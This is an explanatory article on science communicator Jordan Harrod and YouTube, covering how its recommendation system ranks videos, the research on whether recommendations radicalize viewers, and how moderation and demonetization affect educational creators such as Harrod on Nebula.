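# Jordan Harrod on recommendation algorithms and YouTube

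## Who Jordan Harrod is and how YouTube chooses videos

Jordan Harrod is an American biomedical engineer who makes YouTube videos about artificial intelligence, including one on whether YouTube's recommendations radicalize viewers. She earned a bachelor's degree at Cornell University in 2018 and then joined the Harvard-MIT program in Health Sciences and Technology. She was working on pain and consciousness when MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences profiled her in 2021, but her dissertation was about sleep and Alzheimer's disease. Harvard-MIT Health Sciences and Technology's *Impact of Sleep-Related Factors in Alzheimer’s Disease*, the notice for her April 2026 thesis defense, explains in its abstract that people count as Alzheimer's cases only once a doctor diagnoses them. Anything that changes how often people see doctors can therefore appear to change their risk of the disease. Benzodiazepines,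 a class of sedatives, at first seemed to protect patients, but much of that apparent protection disappeared once Harrod adjusted for how much health care the patients used. Blodgett (2026) lists her among that year's PhD graduates. Synthetic Neurobiology Group's *Jordan Harrod*, a profile on the website of one of her former labs, mentions that her work after graduation includes a consulting practice, part ownership of a streaming platform and more videos about AI.

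The channel began as a hobby in 2018, the year she started the PhD. An early name was everydAI, and an entry in a directory of teaching resources, AI4K12's *EverydAI*, gives her stated focus as "the ways we interact with artificial intelligence every day". She told MIT's interviewer that she hadn't seen many people discussing the subject casually, so she did it for fun. Her most popular video at the time of the interview explained how exam-proctoring software detects cheating. The channel had 70,000 subscribers in August 2021 and about 86,000 on April 5, 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Jordan Harrod*. YouTube's channel page, *Jordan Harrod*, gives the newest count, 88,800, which dates from April 2026 at the latest. Harrod also posts to Nebula, a subscription video service. In an undated email interview with NameOfUser57, in *Jordan Harrod* on a fan wiki about YouTube, she said the channel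 had become "a second job", but that she did not plan to do it full-time.

She has made few public statements about recommendation. The longest text in her own words is AI6P's *AISW #056*, the transcript of an interview from March 17, 2025 that lasted more than an hour and dealt mostly with AI tools, ownership of data and trust in companies. In the email interview, she also briefly discusses YouTube's copyright and demonetization policies (demonetization means limiting or removing a video's advertising income, though the video may stay online). Her argument about radicalization comes secondhand from *Is The YouTube Algorithm Radicalizing You?* (Eevee, 2021), a forum post that summarizes the video in a few paragraphs. The published descriptions of a talk, *AI Literacy, or Why Understanding AI Will Help You Every Day* (Harrod, 2019), and a podcast episode, *Jordan Harrod on being an AI researcher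 and educator* (AI Talk, 2021), cover her career and the case for AI literacy, not video ranking.

Harrod also has some ties to the company. Her consulting profile, Intro's *Jordan Harrod*, lists YouTube and Google among the organizations she has worked with on "AI strategy and implementation", and she told AI6P that she gets early access to most versions of Gemini, Google's AI model, because she knows people at DeepMind, Google's AI lab. Advising on AI strategy does not mean she has seen the ranking system, and she does not explain how it works in any of these texts. The sources for that are YouTube and outside researchers.

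### How a recommendation system works

A recommendation system is software that chooses and orders the items a platform shows each user. On YouTube, recommendations appear mainly on the homepage and in the "Up Next" panel beside the playing video. In a 2021 YouTube post, an executive who had spent over a decade building the system said recommendations drive more viewing than either channel subscriptions or search. Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, had earlier put the share at 70% of viewing, according to Quartz's *YouTube’s recommendations drive 70% of what we watch*.

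YouTube bases its recommendations on records of what people do, which it calls signals. It lists clicks, watch time, survey responses, shares, likes and dislikes, and the system takes in more than 80 billion signals every day. Viewers can pause, edit or delete their search and watch history, and according to a YouTube leaflet, searches and views in a browser's Incognito mode do not affect recommendations.

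No platform can score billions of videos every time someone opens the homepage, so the system narrows the field first. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022), platforms usually begin with a moderation filter that removes items in undesirable categories. A relatively crude candidate generator then picks a subset of the remaining items as plausible ones to show the user. YouTube bases much of this selection on similarities between viewers. If many people who like the same tennis videos as you also watch jazz, jazz videos become candidates for you, even if you have never played one. YouTube contrasts this with platforms that spread content through a user's social connections.

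Next, a model estimates how the viewer would respond to each candidate. Digital Media, Society, and Culture's *How YouTube determines what videos you watch* describes a design for YouTube that Google engineers Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin published in 2016. It used two neural networks, one to generate candidates and one to rank them. Holloway's *Recommendation Algorithms*, a book chapter on the same work, lists some of the ranking network's inputs: which videos the person has watched, the language of the viewer and of the video, the time since the last watch, and how many times the system has already offered the item. The output was a single number, the expected watch time.

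The system then sorts the candidates by a primary measure, usually the likelihood that the user will engage with the item, and partly reorders the list to serve secondary goals. YouTube's post gives examples of possible secondary goals, including mixing in topics other than the one the viewer has just watched and lowering the rank of videos that come close to breaking its rules.

Finally, the viewer clicks or scrolls past, and that response becomes new data for the model. The system gets direct evidence only about how people respond to the videos it has shown them. If a video never makes the candidate list for some group of viewers, it gets no clicks from that group's recommendations, so the system has no evidence that leaving it out was a mistake. This is one reason outsiders find it hard to separate what viewers want from what the system has offered them.

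The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* argues that public debate treats recommendation systems as black boxes too complicated to understand, even though researchers know a good deal about how they operate. It is harder for outsiders to learn exactly what a given platform trains its model to predict and how much weight each prediction gets.

### YouTube's account: clicks, minutes, then surveys

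Engagement optimization means ranking items by predicted behavior, such as clicks, watch time or likes. YouTube has more than once changed which behavior it ranks by, and it explains why in its 2021 post.

When work on recommendations began in 2008, YouTube ranked videos by popularity and put the top ones on a single "Trending" page. Few people watched them. Most viewing came from searches and from links that people shared elsewhere. YouTube then based personalized recommendations largely on clicks, assuming that people click only on videos they want to watch.

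By 2011 YouTube had found the flaw in ranking videos by clicks. It gives the example of a fan looking for Wimbledon highlights who clicks on a promising title and thumbnail and finds someone in a bedroom talking about the match. The fan keeps trying other videos, and the system counts each disappointing click as a success. In 2012 YouTube added watch time, which distinguishes 20 minutes spent on highlights from a few seconds spent on the bedroom commentary. Views immediately dropped by 20%, but YouTube kept the change on the grounds that it delivered more value to viewers.

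Watch time is also a flawed measure. The executive gives the example of staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language. So YouTube began surveying viewers, asking them to rate a video from one to five stars and to give a reason for a high or low rating. Only videos with four or five stars count toward what the company calls "valued watchtime". Since most people never fill in a survey, YouTube trained a model on the answers it does get to predict how everyone else would have answered. It checks the predictions against some real answers that it keeps out of the training data.

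That check is sensible but limited, because it only tests whether the model can predict the ratings of people who answer surveys. If people who ignore surveys feel differently about what they watch, the held-back answers won't show it.

YouTube says that clicks, watch time and the other signals "can be overruled". It concedes in the post that someone may be very satisfied by videos claiming the Earth is flat, but says it does not want to recommend them. For news and information, human evaluators use published guidelines to judge the quality of videos and channels, and a model trained on their judgments extends the assessments to the whole site. YouTube promotes news and information videos that score high for authoritativeness. It also demotes videos labelled "borderline", which come close to breaking its rules without doing so.

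It is hard to say how much of this still holds, because the post is five years old and YouTube may well have changed the system since. Shopify's *YouTube Algorithm*, a guide to getting views in 2026 from a company that sells e-commerce software, describes a personalized engine that ranks videos using comments, watch history, video descriptions and viewing behavior. This is compatible with the older account, but it is second-hand marketing advice and weak evidence of how YouTube now weighs minutes watched against survey answers.

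### Two invented videos

An example with made-up numbers shows why the choice of measure matters. Suppose YouTube has one free slot on its homepage and two candidate videos, each of which it has shown 100 times to similar viewers.

| Per 100 showings | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 10 | 4 |
| Minutes watched per click | 2 | 9 |
| Total minutes watched | 20 | 36 |
| Share of minutes that viewers rate as satisfying | 90% | 40% |
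| Satisfying minutes | 18 | 14.4 |

A system that ranks by clicks picks A, by 10 clicks to 4. One that ranks by watch time picks B, by 36 minutes to 20. If the system also accounts for satisfaction, A leads again, by 18 minutes to 14.4. The videos and viewers are the same each time, and all three systems optimize for engagement in the ordinary sense, so knowing that YouTube "optimizes for engagement" is not enough to tell which video a viewer will see.

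The last ranking comes from multiplying three quantities:

expected satisfying minutes per showing = chance of a click × minutes watched per click × share of minutes rated satisfying

This gives 0.10 × 2 × 0.9 = 0.18 minutes for A and 0.04 × 9 × 0.4 = 0.144 minutes for B. With everything else fixed, B overtakes A if viewers rate more than half of its minutes as satisfying, because 0.04 × 9 × 0.5 = 0.18. The result therefore depends heavily on the survey model. If the model wrongly put B's share at 55% instead of 40%, B would score 0.198 and take the slot, and its viewers would be less satisfied than predicted.

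The example also fits what YouTube reported about 2012. Moving from clicks to watch time replaces A with B, which reduces views and increases minutes watched. A fall in views is therefore roughly what one would expect, and does not by itself show whether viewers were better or worse off.

Real ranking is more complicated than this. YouTube surveys viewers about a whole video, not each minute of it, so the share in the table stands for the part of the watch time that comes from viewers who would give four or five stars. The system also makes separate predictions for each person, so someone who always abandons long videos might get A while a more patient viewer gets B. The weight of each signal varies by person too. According to YouTube's post, if someone shares everything, including videos they rate at one or two stars, their shares will count for little. Quality ratings can then change the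 order. If the classifier labeled A as borderline, YouTube would demote it despite its lead on satisfaction.

YouTube disputes that such demotions always reduce viewing time. It reports that when it demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months compared with placing no limits on them. The post does not describe how the test was designed, so the figure is best treated as a company's claim about itself. The example makes the claim at least plausible, since a video that wins clicks but loses viewers after two minutes can easily take a slot from one that would have held them for longer.

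In the 2025 interview with AI6P, Harrod described a very similar problem in medicine. Software that decided which patients should get extra care relied heavily on how much had been spent on their health. Spending is a poor guide to how sick someone is, because poorer patients spend less for the same illness, and the software passed over people of color and people who were poor. It used spending to measure sickness much as YouTube uses minutes watched to measure value. Harrod concluded that no system is free of bias and that "you just get to choose what the bias is." This applies fairly directly to the choice between A and B, though she was discussing bias in AI generally and not recommendations.

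## Does YouTube's algorithm radicalize viewers? Harrod's answer and the evidence

Harrod gave her answer in the title of her video, "Is The YouTube Algorithm Radicalizing You? It's Complicated." The summary that Eevee posted to the Effective Altruism Forum on March 1, 2021, attributes five points to her. The studies she reviewed reached different conclusions about whether the algorithm was to blame for radicalization. The researchers chose the channels and sorted them by ideology themselves, and they disagreed on how to sort them. They all collected recommendations while logged out, although YouTube knows more about the tastes of logged-in users. YouTube had reduced the reach of radicalizing content, largely by removing videos. Many other websites and individuals also spread such material, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one of them.

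Later research has largely addressed the objection about logged-out viewing, and most of it is evidence against the idea that YouTube radicalizes people in large numbers. The problem of classifying channels has been harder to solve.

### What the early studies found

The radicalization claim is that recommendations move viewers toward more extreme videos than they would otherwise watch. Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist, made it famous in a New York Times opinion piece in March 2018. *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism* (Morris, 2018) describes the informal experiment behind it, in which an interest in left-wing topics led to recommendations for left-wing conspiracy theories, and an interest in conservative topics led to right-wing ones. Tufekci wrote that YouTube may be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century".

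Researchers then tried to measure the effect with bots, automated browsers that load videos and record what YouTube recommends. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022) compares two early studies that used bots with no viewing history. Ribeiro's team found that about 5% of the paths through the recommendations led from moderate to extreme channels, while Ledwich and Zaitsev put the figure at 16%. Yet Ledwich and Zaitsev, who looked at 800 political channels, concluded that YouTube favors mainstream and politically neutral channels over radical ones, according to *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024).

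Ribeiro's team also examined the comments of nearly 6 million users. People who commented on milder right-wing channels were more likely to comment later on "alt-right" ones. This shows some viewers moving toward more extreme channels, but Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* that it can't separate the algorithm's influence from what those people already wanted.

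*Systematic review*, a 2022 survey of 23 studies, gives a sense of the literature Harrod was looking at. It did not pool the results because the studies' designs and outcome measures varied too much. Seven of the studies were about extremist content and two were about radicalization as a process, while the others covered subjects such as conspiracy theories, pseudoscience and unsafe videos for children. Studies this different can produce conflicting results even if none of them is flawed.

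### Amplification compared with what?

Algorithmic amplification is the extra exposure a recommendation system gives an item compared with a stated alternative way of showing content. Whether YouTube amplifies extreme videos can therefore depend on the alternative chosen. Suppose 5 of every 100 videos that YouTube recommends to a viewer are extreme, compared with 1 in 100 on a list of the country's most popular videos and 8 in 100 in a plain feed of new uploads from the viewer's subscriptions. YouTube then amplifies extreme videos compared with the popularity list but reduces exposure to them compared with the subscription feed.

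Extreme videos can also find an audience without amplification. Anyone can find a video that YouTube hosts by searching for it or following a link from another site. Some viewers want extreme videos and would look for them whatever YouTube recommended. Munger argues in *Susan Wojcicki Wants You To Think That YouTube's Algorithm is All-Powerful* that public debate settled on the recommendation algorithm too early.

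Testing whether YouTube's recommendations radicalize a viewer requires comparing what that person watched with what they would have watched without the recommendations. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) give the example of a bot that clicks only on recommendations and ends up watching partisan videos. If a person with the same history who ignored every recommendation would have watched videos at least as partisan, the recommendations did not make the viewing more partisan.

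### How much depends on the labels

A hypothetical study shows why Harrod's objection about classification matters. A researcher collects 100 recommendations that appear beside videos from centrist channels. Thirty go to mainstream channels, 30 to partisan ones and 40 to channels that could reasonably go in either group, such as a talk show whose host interviews politicians from both parties but has strong views on a few issues. If the researcher labels those 40 partisan, 70% of the recommendations lead away from the center. Labeling them mainstream reduces that share to 30%, even though YouTube's recommendations are the same. The researcher can therefore conclude only that between 30% and 70% lead away from the center.

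*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) combined three experts' lists to get 322 "alternative" channels, meaning ones that try to make discredited views look unfairly marginalized. Only nine were on all three lists, and about three-quarters were on just one. The experts were looking for somewhat different things, so the small overlap doesn't reflect disagreement alone. Still, how a single channel is labeled can matter a lot. Joe Rogan's channel, which was on all three lists, accounted for 21.8% of the time participants spent on alternative channels.

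Other researchers score videos on a scale instead of relying on lists. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, looked at who had shared each video on Twitter and counted how many well-known left-wing accounts (L) and right-wing accounts (R) those people followed:

slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

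A video with 32 right-wing follows and 8 left-wing ones scores 0.6 and is classed as "very right", while one with 31 and 9 scores 0.55 and is classed as "right". A scale makes the rules explicit, but someone still has to choose the cutoffs. Liu's team also warns that the method may be unreliable when few people have shared a video.

The objection most weakens raw counts, such as the share of recommendations that go to extreme channels. It matters less when a researcher compares two groups of bots and scores their videos in the same way, because many labeling mistakes affect both groups and partly cancel out.

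### Studies with real users

Harrod's worry about logged-out viewing was reasonable. Hosseinmardi's team found that recommendations matched viewing history to a different degree in logged-out browsers than in logged-in accounts. But the objection did not apply to all research in the field. *Deradicalizing YouTube* (2022) describes misinformation audits in which researchers created Google accounts with different watch histories.

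According to Eevee's summary, Harrod thought researchers could solve the problem by using real accounts, which would raise privacy concerns, or by getting access to YouTube's own data, but that typical academics were unlikely to manage either. But two teams had already collected data from real users in 2020, with their consent, through software installed in their browsers.

Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* describes one of these projects. In fall 2020 the researchers gave each of 527 YouTube users one of 25 starting videos and a fixed rule to follow for 20 steps, such as always clicking the third recommendation. Users kept their real histories but couldn't choose what to click, so the study measured what YouTube recommended rather than what they wanted to watch. Liberals and conservatives got slightly different recommendations that overlapped heavily. Fourteen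 people, or about 3%, ended up in a "rabbit hole", where recommendations were both narrow and more extreme than 95% of all recommendations in the study.

The researchers also found that recommendations drifted slightly to the right, whatever the viewer's politics. They could not tell whether the algorithm favored conservative videos or YouTube simply had more of them. The direction is also disputed. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026) cites a paper titled "YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States".

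Chen's team recorded what 1,181 American adults watched, and what YouTube recommended to them, as they browsed freely between July and December 2020. Fifteen percent watched at least one video from an alternative channel, and 6% watched at least one from an extremist channel, a category that includes white supremacist channels. The team then counted "rabbit hole" events, adding a further condition for each successive count.

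| Condition | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The new channel was of a more extreme type than the previous one | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The person did not subscribe to the new channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The person did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Only 1.0% of participants met all four conditions and ended up at an extremist channel, but the last two conditions are strict. Someone who subscribed in 2018 because of a recommendation would count in 2020 as already wanting the content. Chen and colleagues treat the figures as a lower bound.

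Both projects cover YouTube after 2019, when the company changed its system to recommend less borderline content. An earlier study by Hosseinmardi's group used the browsing records of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 through 2019, which includes the period Tufekci was writing about. On average, consumption of radical videos did not grow over time or during long sessions, and it was closely related to what people read elsewhere on the internet. But Haroon and colleagues' 2022 paper reports that, in the same study, 31.8% of views of extreme videos came from video recommendations and 8.5% from the homepage. Recommendations clearly led to many of these views, even if many of the people clicking on them would have found something similar anyway. The study measured viewing, and its records could not show which recommendations people had seen and ignored.

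### What trained bots add

Haroon's team tried to isolate the algorithm by training 100,000 bots, each of which watched 100 videos from one of five political positions between very left and very right. The bots then followed "Up Next" recommendations for 20 steps. Harrod's objection still partly applies because the bots never logged in, according to a footnote in the 2022 version. YouTube personalized their recommendations with cookies instead.

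YouTube showed the bots a lot of the kind of video they had already watched. The first video on the homepage was very right for 65.5% of the very-right bots and very left for 58.0% of the very-left ones. Following recommendations made the videos only slightly more extreme. On the scale from −1 to +1, the average for very-right bots rose from 0.77 to 0.79. The published paper describes these increases as small, whereas the preprint's abstract referred to "increasingly radical content".

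The more worrying result concerns channels that earlier researchers had listed as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic. These channels supplied 1.2% of recommendations at the first step and 2.5% at the tenth, and 36.1% of the bots encountered at least one. Haroon and colleagues rightly find it disturbing that bots got these recommendations without having watched any such channel. But the 36.1% is less dramatic than it sounds, because if each of 20 recommendations had an independent 2% chance of coming from one of these channels, about 33% of bots (1 − 0.98²⁰) would encounter at least one even with no drift. The list is also broad, with channels labeled "Socialist" and "ReligiousConservative" alongside "QAnon" and "WhiteIdentitarian", so Harrod's point about labels applies here too.

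Hosseinmardi's 2023 paper comes closest to testing the radicalization claim directly. The team ran logged-in bots in early 2023, using the viewing histories of 125 real people from October 2021 to December 2022 and deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right videos. Four bots watched the same 60 videos from a person's history. One then went on to watch the next 60 videos that the person had actually watched. The others chose from YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule, for example by always taking the top video in the sidebar. The researchers calculated:

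preference = partisanship of the person's own viewing − partisanship of the rule-following bot's viewing

A positive number means the person chose more partisan videos than the recommendations alone would have supplied. The baseline gap in their regression was 0.029 for the top sidebar video and 0.047 for a random homepage video, on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.08. The gap was small for centrists and grew with the amount of far-right content in a person's history. A smaller experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results.

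The team also tested what happens when someone loses interest in far-right videos. After bots switched to a centrist's viewing history, far-right recommendations essentially disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos. A few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

These results are compatible with those from Haroon's bots, because recommendations can lean heavily toward a viewer's politics and still be milder than what that viewer would pick. One weakness of the comparison is that the people whose histories the bots copied had been using YouTube with recommendations on, perhaps for years. The equation's measure of preference may therefore include tastes that earlier recommendations helped to form. A bot that picks videos by rule also can't show what happens when a person repeatedly chooses the most extreme video on offer.

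The newest work mostly supports the view that YouTube matches recommendations to past viewing. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026), on the 2022 French presidential campaign, reports that far-left and far-right channels made up the vast majority of politically labeled recommendations. They did so from the first step, so this is not evidence of a gradual shift toward extremes. Users were also much more likely to get videos that fit the politics of what they had watched, whether that was centrist or left-wing. *Gender Bias in YouTube Exposure* (2026) reports mostly neutral content, which made up 63.3% of what accounts with male-coded profiles received and 70.9% of what those with female-coded profiles received. The two results are not directly comparable because the French one covers only politically labeled recommendations.

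### Do slanted recommendations change opinions?

Radicalization means a change in what people believe, which is different from exposure or viewing. Liu's team measured opinions directly in four experiments with 8,883 Americans between 2021 and 2024. They built an imitation of YouTube and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In the first three experiments, people watched up to five videos and chose each new one from four recommendations. Depending on the group they were in, either two or three of the four agreed with the video they had just watched.

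The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had little effect on their opinions. The researchers could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on an opinion scale from 0 to 1, but most estimates were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions were in the third experiment, where conservatives moved 0.03 to the right and moderates who started with a conservative video moved 0.05.

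This is good evidence against large, quick effects, but the difference between the two versions was modest. On average, the slanted version raised the share of videos that people chose from their own side by 6 percentage points for liberals and 12 for conservatives, which is only about a quarter to half of a video more over four choices. In the fourth experiment, a tougher test, people could not choose their videos, and some watched a sequence about the minimum wage that became steadily more extreme. Their opinions moved no more than those of people whose sequence stayed at the same level.

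This evidence cannot rule out effects that build up over months, or effects on a small group of susceptible people. The recommendations were not personalized. People who answer surveys about the minimum wage may also tell us little about how someone comes to believe in a violent conspiracy theory. The researchers avoided subjects such as white nationalism for ethical reasons.

### Removing videos and lowering their rank

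Harrod attributed most of the fall in the reach of radicalizing content to its removal. By January 2021, 77 of the 290 extremist channels on Chen's list were gone, compared with 20 of the 322 alternative channels, although some owners may have taken down their own.

But YouTube's best-known figures concern ranking. After the 2019 changes, it reported that watch time from recommendations of borderline content and harmful misinformation had fallen by 50%. That content stayed online, but YouTube recommended it less. Chen and colleagues write that problematic videos also became rarer in the recommendations shown to bots that explored the site during and after 2019. They add that nobody had checked YouTube's own figures against behavioral data. How much each measure contributed to the decline is unclear, so "largely by removing" is too strong for this evidence.

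Removal may also just send people elsewhere. Hosseinmardi's team cites research finding that the closure of Parler, a right-wing social network, had little effect on how much conspiratorial content its users consumed overall. This fits Harrod's point about the larger information system. So does Chen's finding that 52.4% of visits to alternative channels and 46.6% of visits to extremist ones came from outside YouTube. However, the figure for mainstream news channels was 41.7%, so arriving from elsewhere is common for them too.

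### The case that recommendations do harm

The best argument against YouTube concerns a small group of viewers, whom averages can hide. In Chen's data, 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. When people were watching an extremist video, 54.3% of the recommendations beside it were for alternative or extremist channels. Viewers followed these recommendations disproportionately, and 73.8% of the recommendations they followed led to such channels. An algorithm that only matches existing tastes can still keep recommending extremist videos to a committed viewer. At YouTube's scale, even a small percentage of viewers can be a large number of people, since 1% of American adults is more than two million.

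YouTube's choices about what to host also matter. The Tech Policy Press article *Perhaps YouTube Fixed Its Algorithm. It Did Not Fix Its Extremism Problem* argues that YouTube bears some responsibility for the volume of hatred and conspiracy theories online, and that blaming a "bad algorithm" lets companies avoid that responsibility. Chen's team also objects to YouTube hosting extremist creators and giving them a way to earn money.

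In YouTube's defense, these viewers mostly seem to have wanted the content already. People who subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 84.7% of views of such channels. People's hostile sexism in 2018 surveys predicted how much time they spent watching these channels in 2020. That order suggests that the attitudes came first but doesn't prove it, because nobody knows what those people watched before 2018. Hosseinmardi's team considers it impossible to recreate YouTube as it was before the 2019 changes, so the strongest version of Tufekci's claim, which is about the site as it was when she used it, may never be properly tested.

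It looks unlikely that YouTube's recommendations have radicalized viewers on a mass scale since then. Much more plausibly, they help hold the attention of a small audience that is already extreme, and occasionally introduce someone new to it.

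## How YouTube's systems affect creators, and Harrod's use of Nebula

YouTube makes at least three separate decisions about each video, though creators often just blame "the algorithm" when a video does badly. It decides which viewers to recommend the video to, whether to restrict or remove it for breaking the rules, and, if the creator has turned on advertising, whether it suits most advertisers. Harrod's best-known complaint, made to the BBC in 2021, is about restriction, but it is easy to mistake for one about recommendations, partly because the decisions can affect one another.

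### Recommending, removing and demonetizing

Automated moderation is software that flags, restricts or removes videos judged to break a platform's rules. Demonetization depends on stricter rules written for advertisers, which also cover things like profanity and sensitive subjects. A video can therefore be allowed on YouTube and still earn very little.

According to YouTube's *Monetization systems or ‘the ads algorithm’ explained*, software checks the title, thumbnail, description, tags and the video itself against the advertising rules. It also looks at comments, likes, whether people watch to the end and what else the audience watches, and may then change its assessment. A video that fails gets a "limited or no ads" icon and will probably earn less. The creator can ask for a human review, and the reviewer's decision is final.

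YouTube tells creators that its recommendation system "doesn't know which videos are monetized and which are not", but adds that violent or graphic content can lead to both demonetization and fewer recommendations. A creator whose video loses ads as its views fall may blame the lost ads for the drop, when the content caused both. Recommendations and ad income are also linked more directly, since removing a video ends both. Recommendations also help determine who watches and comments, which can prompt the ads software to recheck the video.

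Dunna, Keith and colleagues, in *Paying Attention to the Algorithm Behind the Curtain*, tried to measure demonetization from outside YouTube. Between July and September 2020, they checked each video in their sample at least once every two hours, looking in the page's code for signs that YouTube was preparing to show ads. Only 0.48% of the videos lost their ads after publication, including those that later got them back. Smaller channels lost ads more often and were less likely to recover them. YouTube had said it prioritized human reviews of videos with a lot of traffic, which would favor large channels.

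The 0.48% figure probably understates how often creators run into the problem, because the researchers could see only public videos and YouTube recommends uploading a video privately so the ad review can finish before publication. But they also deliberately included many controversial channels, which should raise the figure.

Demonetization was also associated with slower growth. On average, the channels' views grew by 11.8 percentage points less than the researchers' model predicted, and by 30.3 points less for channels with 100,000 to 1 million subscribers. This is consistent with YouTube's account, because a subject that worries advertisers may also put off viewers or limit recommendations. The study would be hard to repeat because in November 2020 YouTube began allowing ads on videos whose creators had not monetized them, so ads no longer show whether a creator is being paid.

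### A video about hate speech

The BBC's *Why popular YouTubers are building their own sites*, published in March 2021, quotes Harrod saying that some topics "would be challenging to cover on YouTube". Her example was a video about how algorithms moderate hate speech, which YouTube's algorithms might flag as hate speech.

She didn't explain how that would happen, but it could happen with a simple classifier, which is software that sorts items into categories. Developers train it on videos that people have labeled as hateful or acceptable. Slurs and threats appear mostly in the hateful ones, so the classifier learns to treat those words as strong evidence. Harrod's video would probably need to quote some hateful posts to show what moderation software catches and misses, and the classifier would find the same words in a transcript of her speech. Her video would differ in its framing, such as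 a sentence explaining that the next quotation is an example. If the training set contained few educational videos, or if the software scored short passages separately, that sentence might hardly change the score. Once the score passed a chosen threshold, the system would restrict the video or send it to a reviewer.

Such a classifier can look very accurate overall and still do badly on educational videos. As an example with invented numbers, suppose people upload 100,000 videos and the company is choosing between a low and a high threshold.

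| Type of video | Uploaded | Flagged, low threshold | Flagged, high threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes hatred | 200 | 180 | 120 |
| Quotes hatred in order to discuss it | 300 | 120 | 30 |
| Anything else | 99,500 | 100 | 20 |

With the low threshold, the classifier misses 20 hateful videos and wrongly flags 220 others. It classifies 99.76% of all uploads correctly, yet it flags 40% of the videos that discuss hatred. The high threshold reduces that share to 10% but misses 80 hateful videos. Better software can reduce both kinds of error, and newer language models are much better at telling quotation from endorsement, so Harrod's video might be safer today than in 2021.

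Her example was hypothetical and concerned moderation, so it is not evidence of what YouTube recommends or how often YouTube makes this mistake. The BBC reported a similar real case, in which YouTube's automatic systems "mistakenly flagged" fellow Nebula creator Lindsay Ellis's video about transphobia in popular culture.

The article adds that a restricted video is unlikely ever to recover the views it lost. This is plausible for a news video, since a successful appeal may come after people have lost interest. It is less obvious for a video explaining how moderation works. YouTube tells creators that publication time is not known to affect a video's long-term performance, and that old videos often find new viewers.

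Harrod's testimony is more useful as evidence that a creator may avoid a subject because of what the software might do. Eschebach, Banovic and McDonald (2025) found the same thing in *Playing "Google's Game"*, for which they interviewed 12 educational YouTubers in August and September 2023. Two had decided against videos on subjects including eugenics, the history of obstetrics and gynecology, and the devastation caused by climate change, because they believed YouTube would demonetize such videos or recommend them less. This avoidance happens whether or not creators are right about YouTube, and no audit of published videos can detect it because the creators never made the videos.

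### What Harrod asked of YouTube

Harrod was fairly sympathetic to YouTube in her undated email interview with NameOfUser57. Asked about its copyright and demonetization policies, she said the company had "a hard needle to thread" in following copyright law and using algorithms to monitor content without suppressing good videos. The choice of threshold in the table is an example of this problem. She also thought YouTube could support creators more as it developed its policies, especially educational creators, whose videos were "often removed" for dealing with topics like World War II. This part of her answer was about removal, which wasn't what she had been asked about. She gave no figures, so "often" probably reflects her impression from the community she worked in.

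She also wanted "more creator input", but she was talking about YouTube's campaigns, not the design of its ranking system.

Creators without a formal say can complain publicly, and many do so on YouTube itself. In *User-generated accountability*, Reynolds and Hallinan (2024) analyzed 250 videos that publicized the platform's failures or harmful policies. Most were vlogs that acknowledged good things about YouTube while criticizing its policies and automated enforcement. Harrod's answers similarly combine praise and criticism.

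Harrod advised new creators to keep uploading but to check regularly that they still enjoyed it. She didn't recommend starting with the intention of "blowing up", because very few people do. She said she wasn't very concerned about views herself, though she hoped to reach 100,000 subscribers before finishing her PhD. The channel had not reached that number around the time of her thesis defense.

### Standard, Nebula and where the money comes from

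By October 2020 Harrod had joined Standard, a company founded by Dave Wiskus that represents educational YouTubers. Tubefilter's *Is The Creator-Owned “Smart YouTuber Mafia” A New Standard For Digital Content?* lists her among roughly 100 members. Standard gave members production help, mentoring, sponsorship opportunities and data about their channels in return for a share of their channel revenue. Members could also buy into the company and received a place on Nebula, Standard's subscription video service. Harrod continued to publish on YouTube.

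Standard built Nebula partly so that its members could experiment. According to Tubefilter, creators commonly fear that a new kind of video will get fewer views, lose them ad income and subscribers, and eventually lead the algorithm to recommend their videos less. YouTube says its system relies more on how viewers respond to each video than on a channel's past results. Two of the creators Eschebach's team interviewed saw views drop on videos with a different narrator or visual style, but neither saw the lasting damage to their channel that they had feared. Two cases are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that this fear may be exaggerated.

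Harrod told the BBC that her subscription income from Nebula was "roughly the same" as her income from AdSense, the Google program that places ads on YouTube videos. Brand sponsorships on YouTube paid far more than either. She is a good source because she could see her own payments, but this is one creator's estimate from 2021, and she gave no amounts.

Even without amounts, it is possible to work out roughly how much of her video income still depended on YouTube. Let A be her income from YouTube ads, and assume Nebula paid the same. If S is her sponsorship income and she had no other income from videos, then:

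share that depends on YouTube = (A + S) / (2A + S)

The share would be two-thirds if sponsorships had paid only as much as ads, and five-sixths if they had paid four times as much. Since she said sponsorships paid far more than anything else, the true share was probably well above two-thirds.

The three decisions would affect these sources of income differently:

| YouTube's decision | Ad income | Sponsorships | Nebula income |
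|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend a video less | Falls with views | Future deals may pay less | No immediate change |
| Remove a video | Stops for that video | Sponsor loses its YouTube audience | The Nebula copy can stay up |
| Demonetize a video | Falls or stops | Little change if views hold up | No change |

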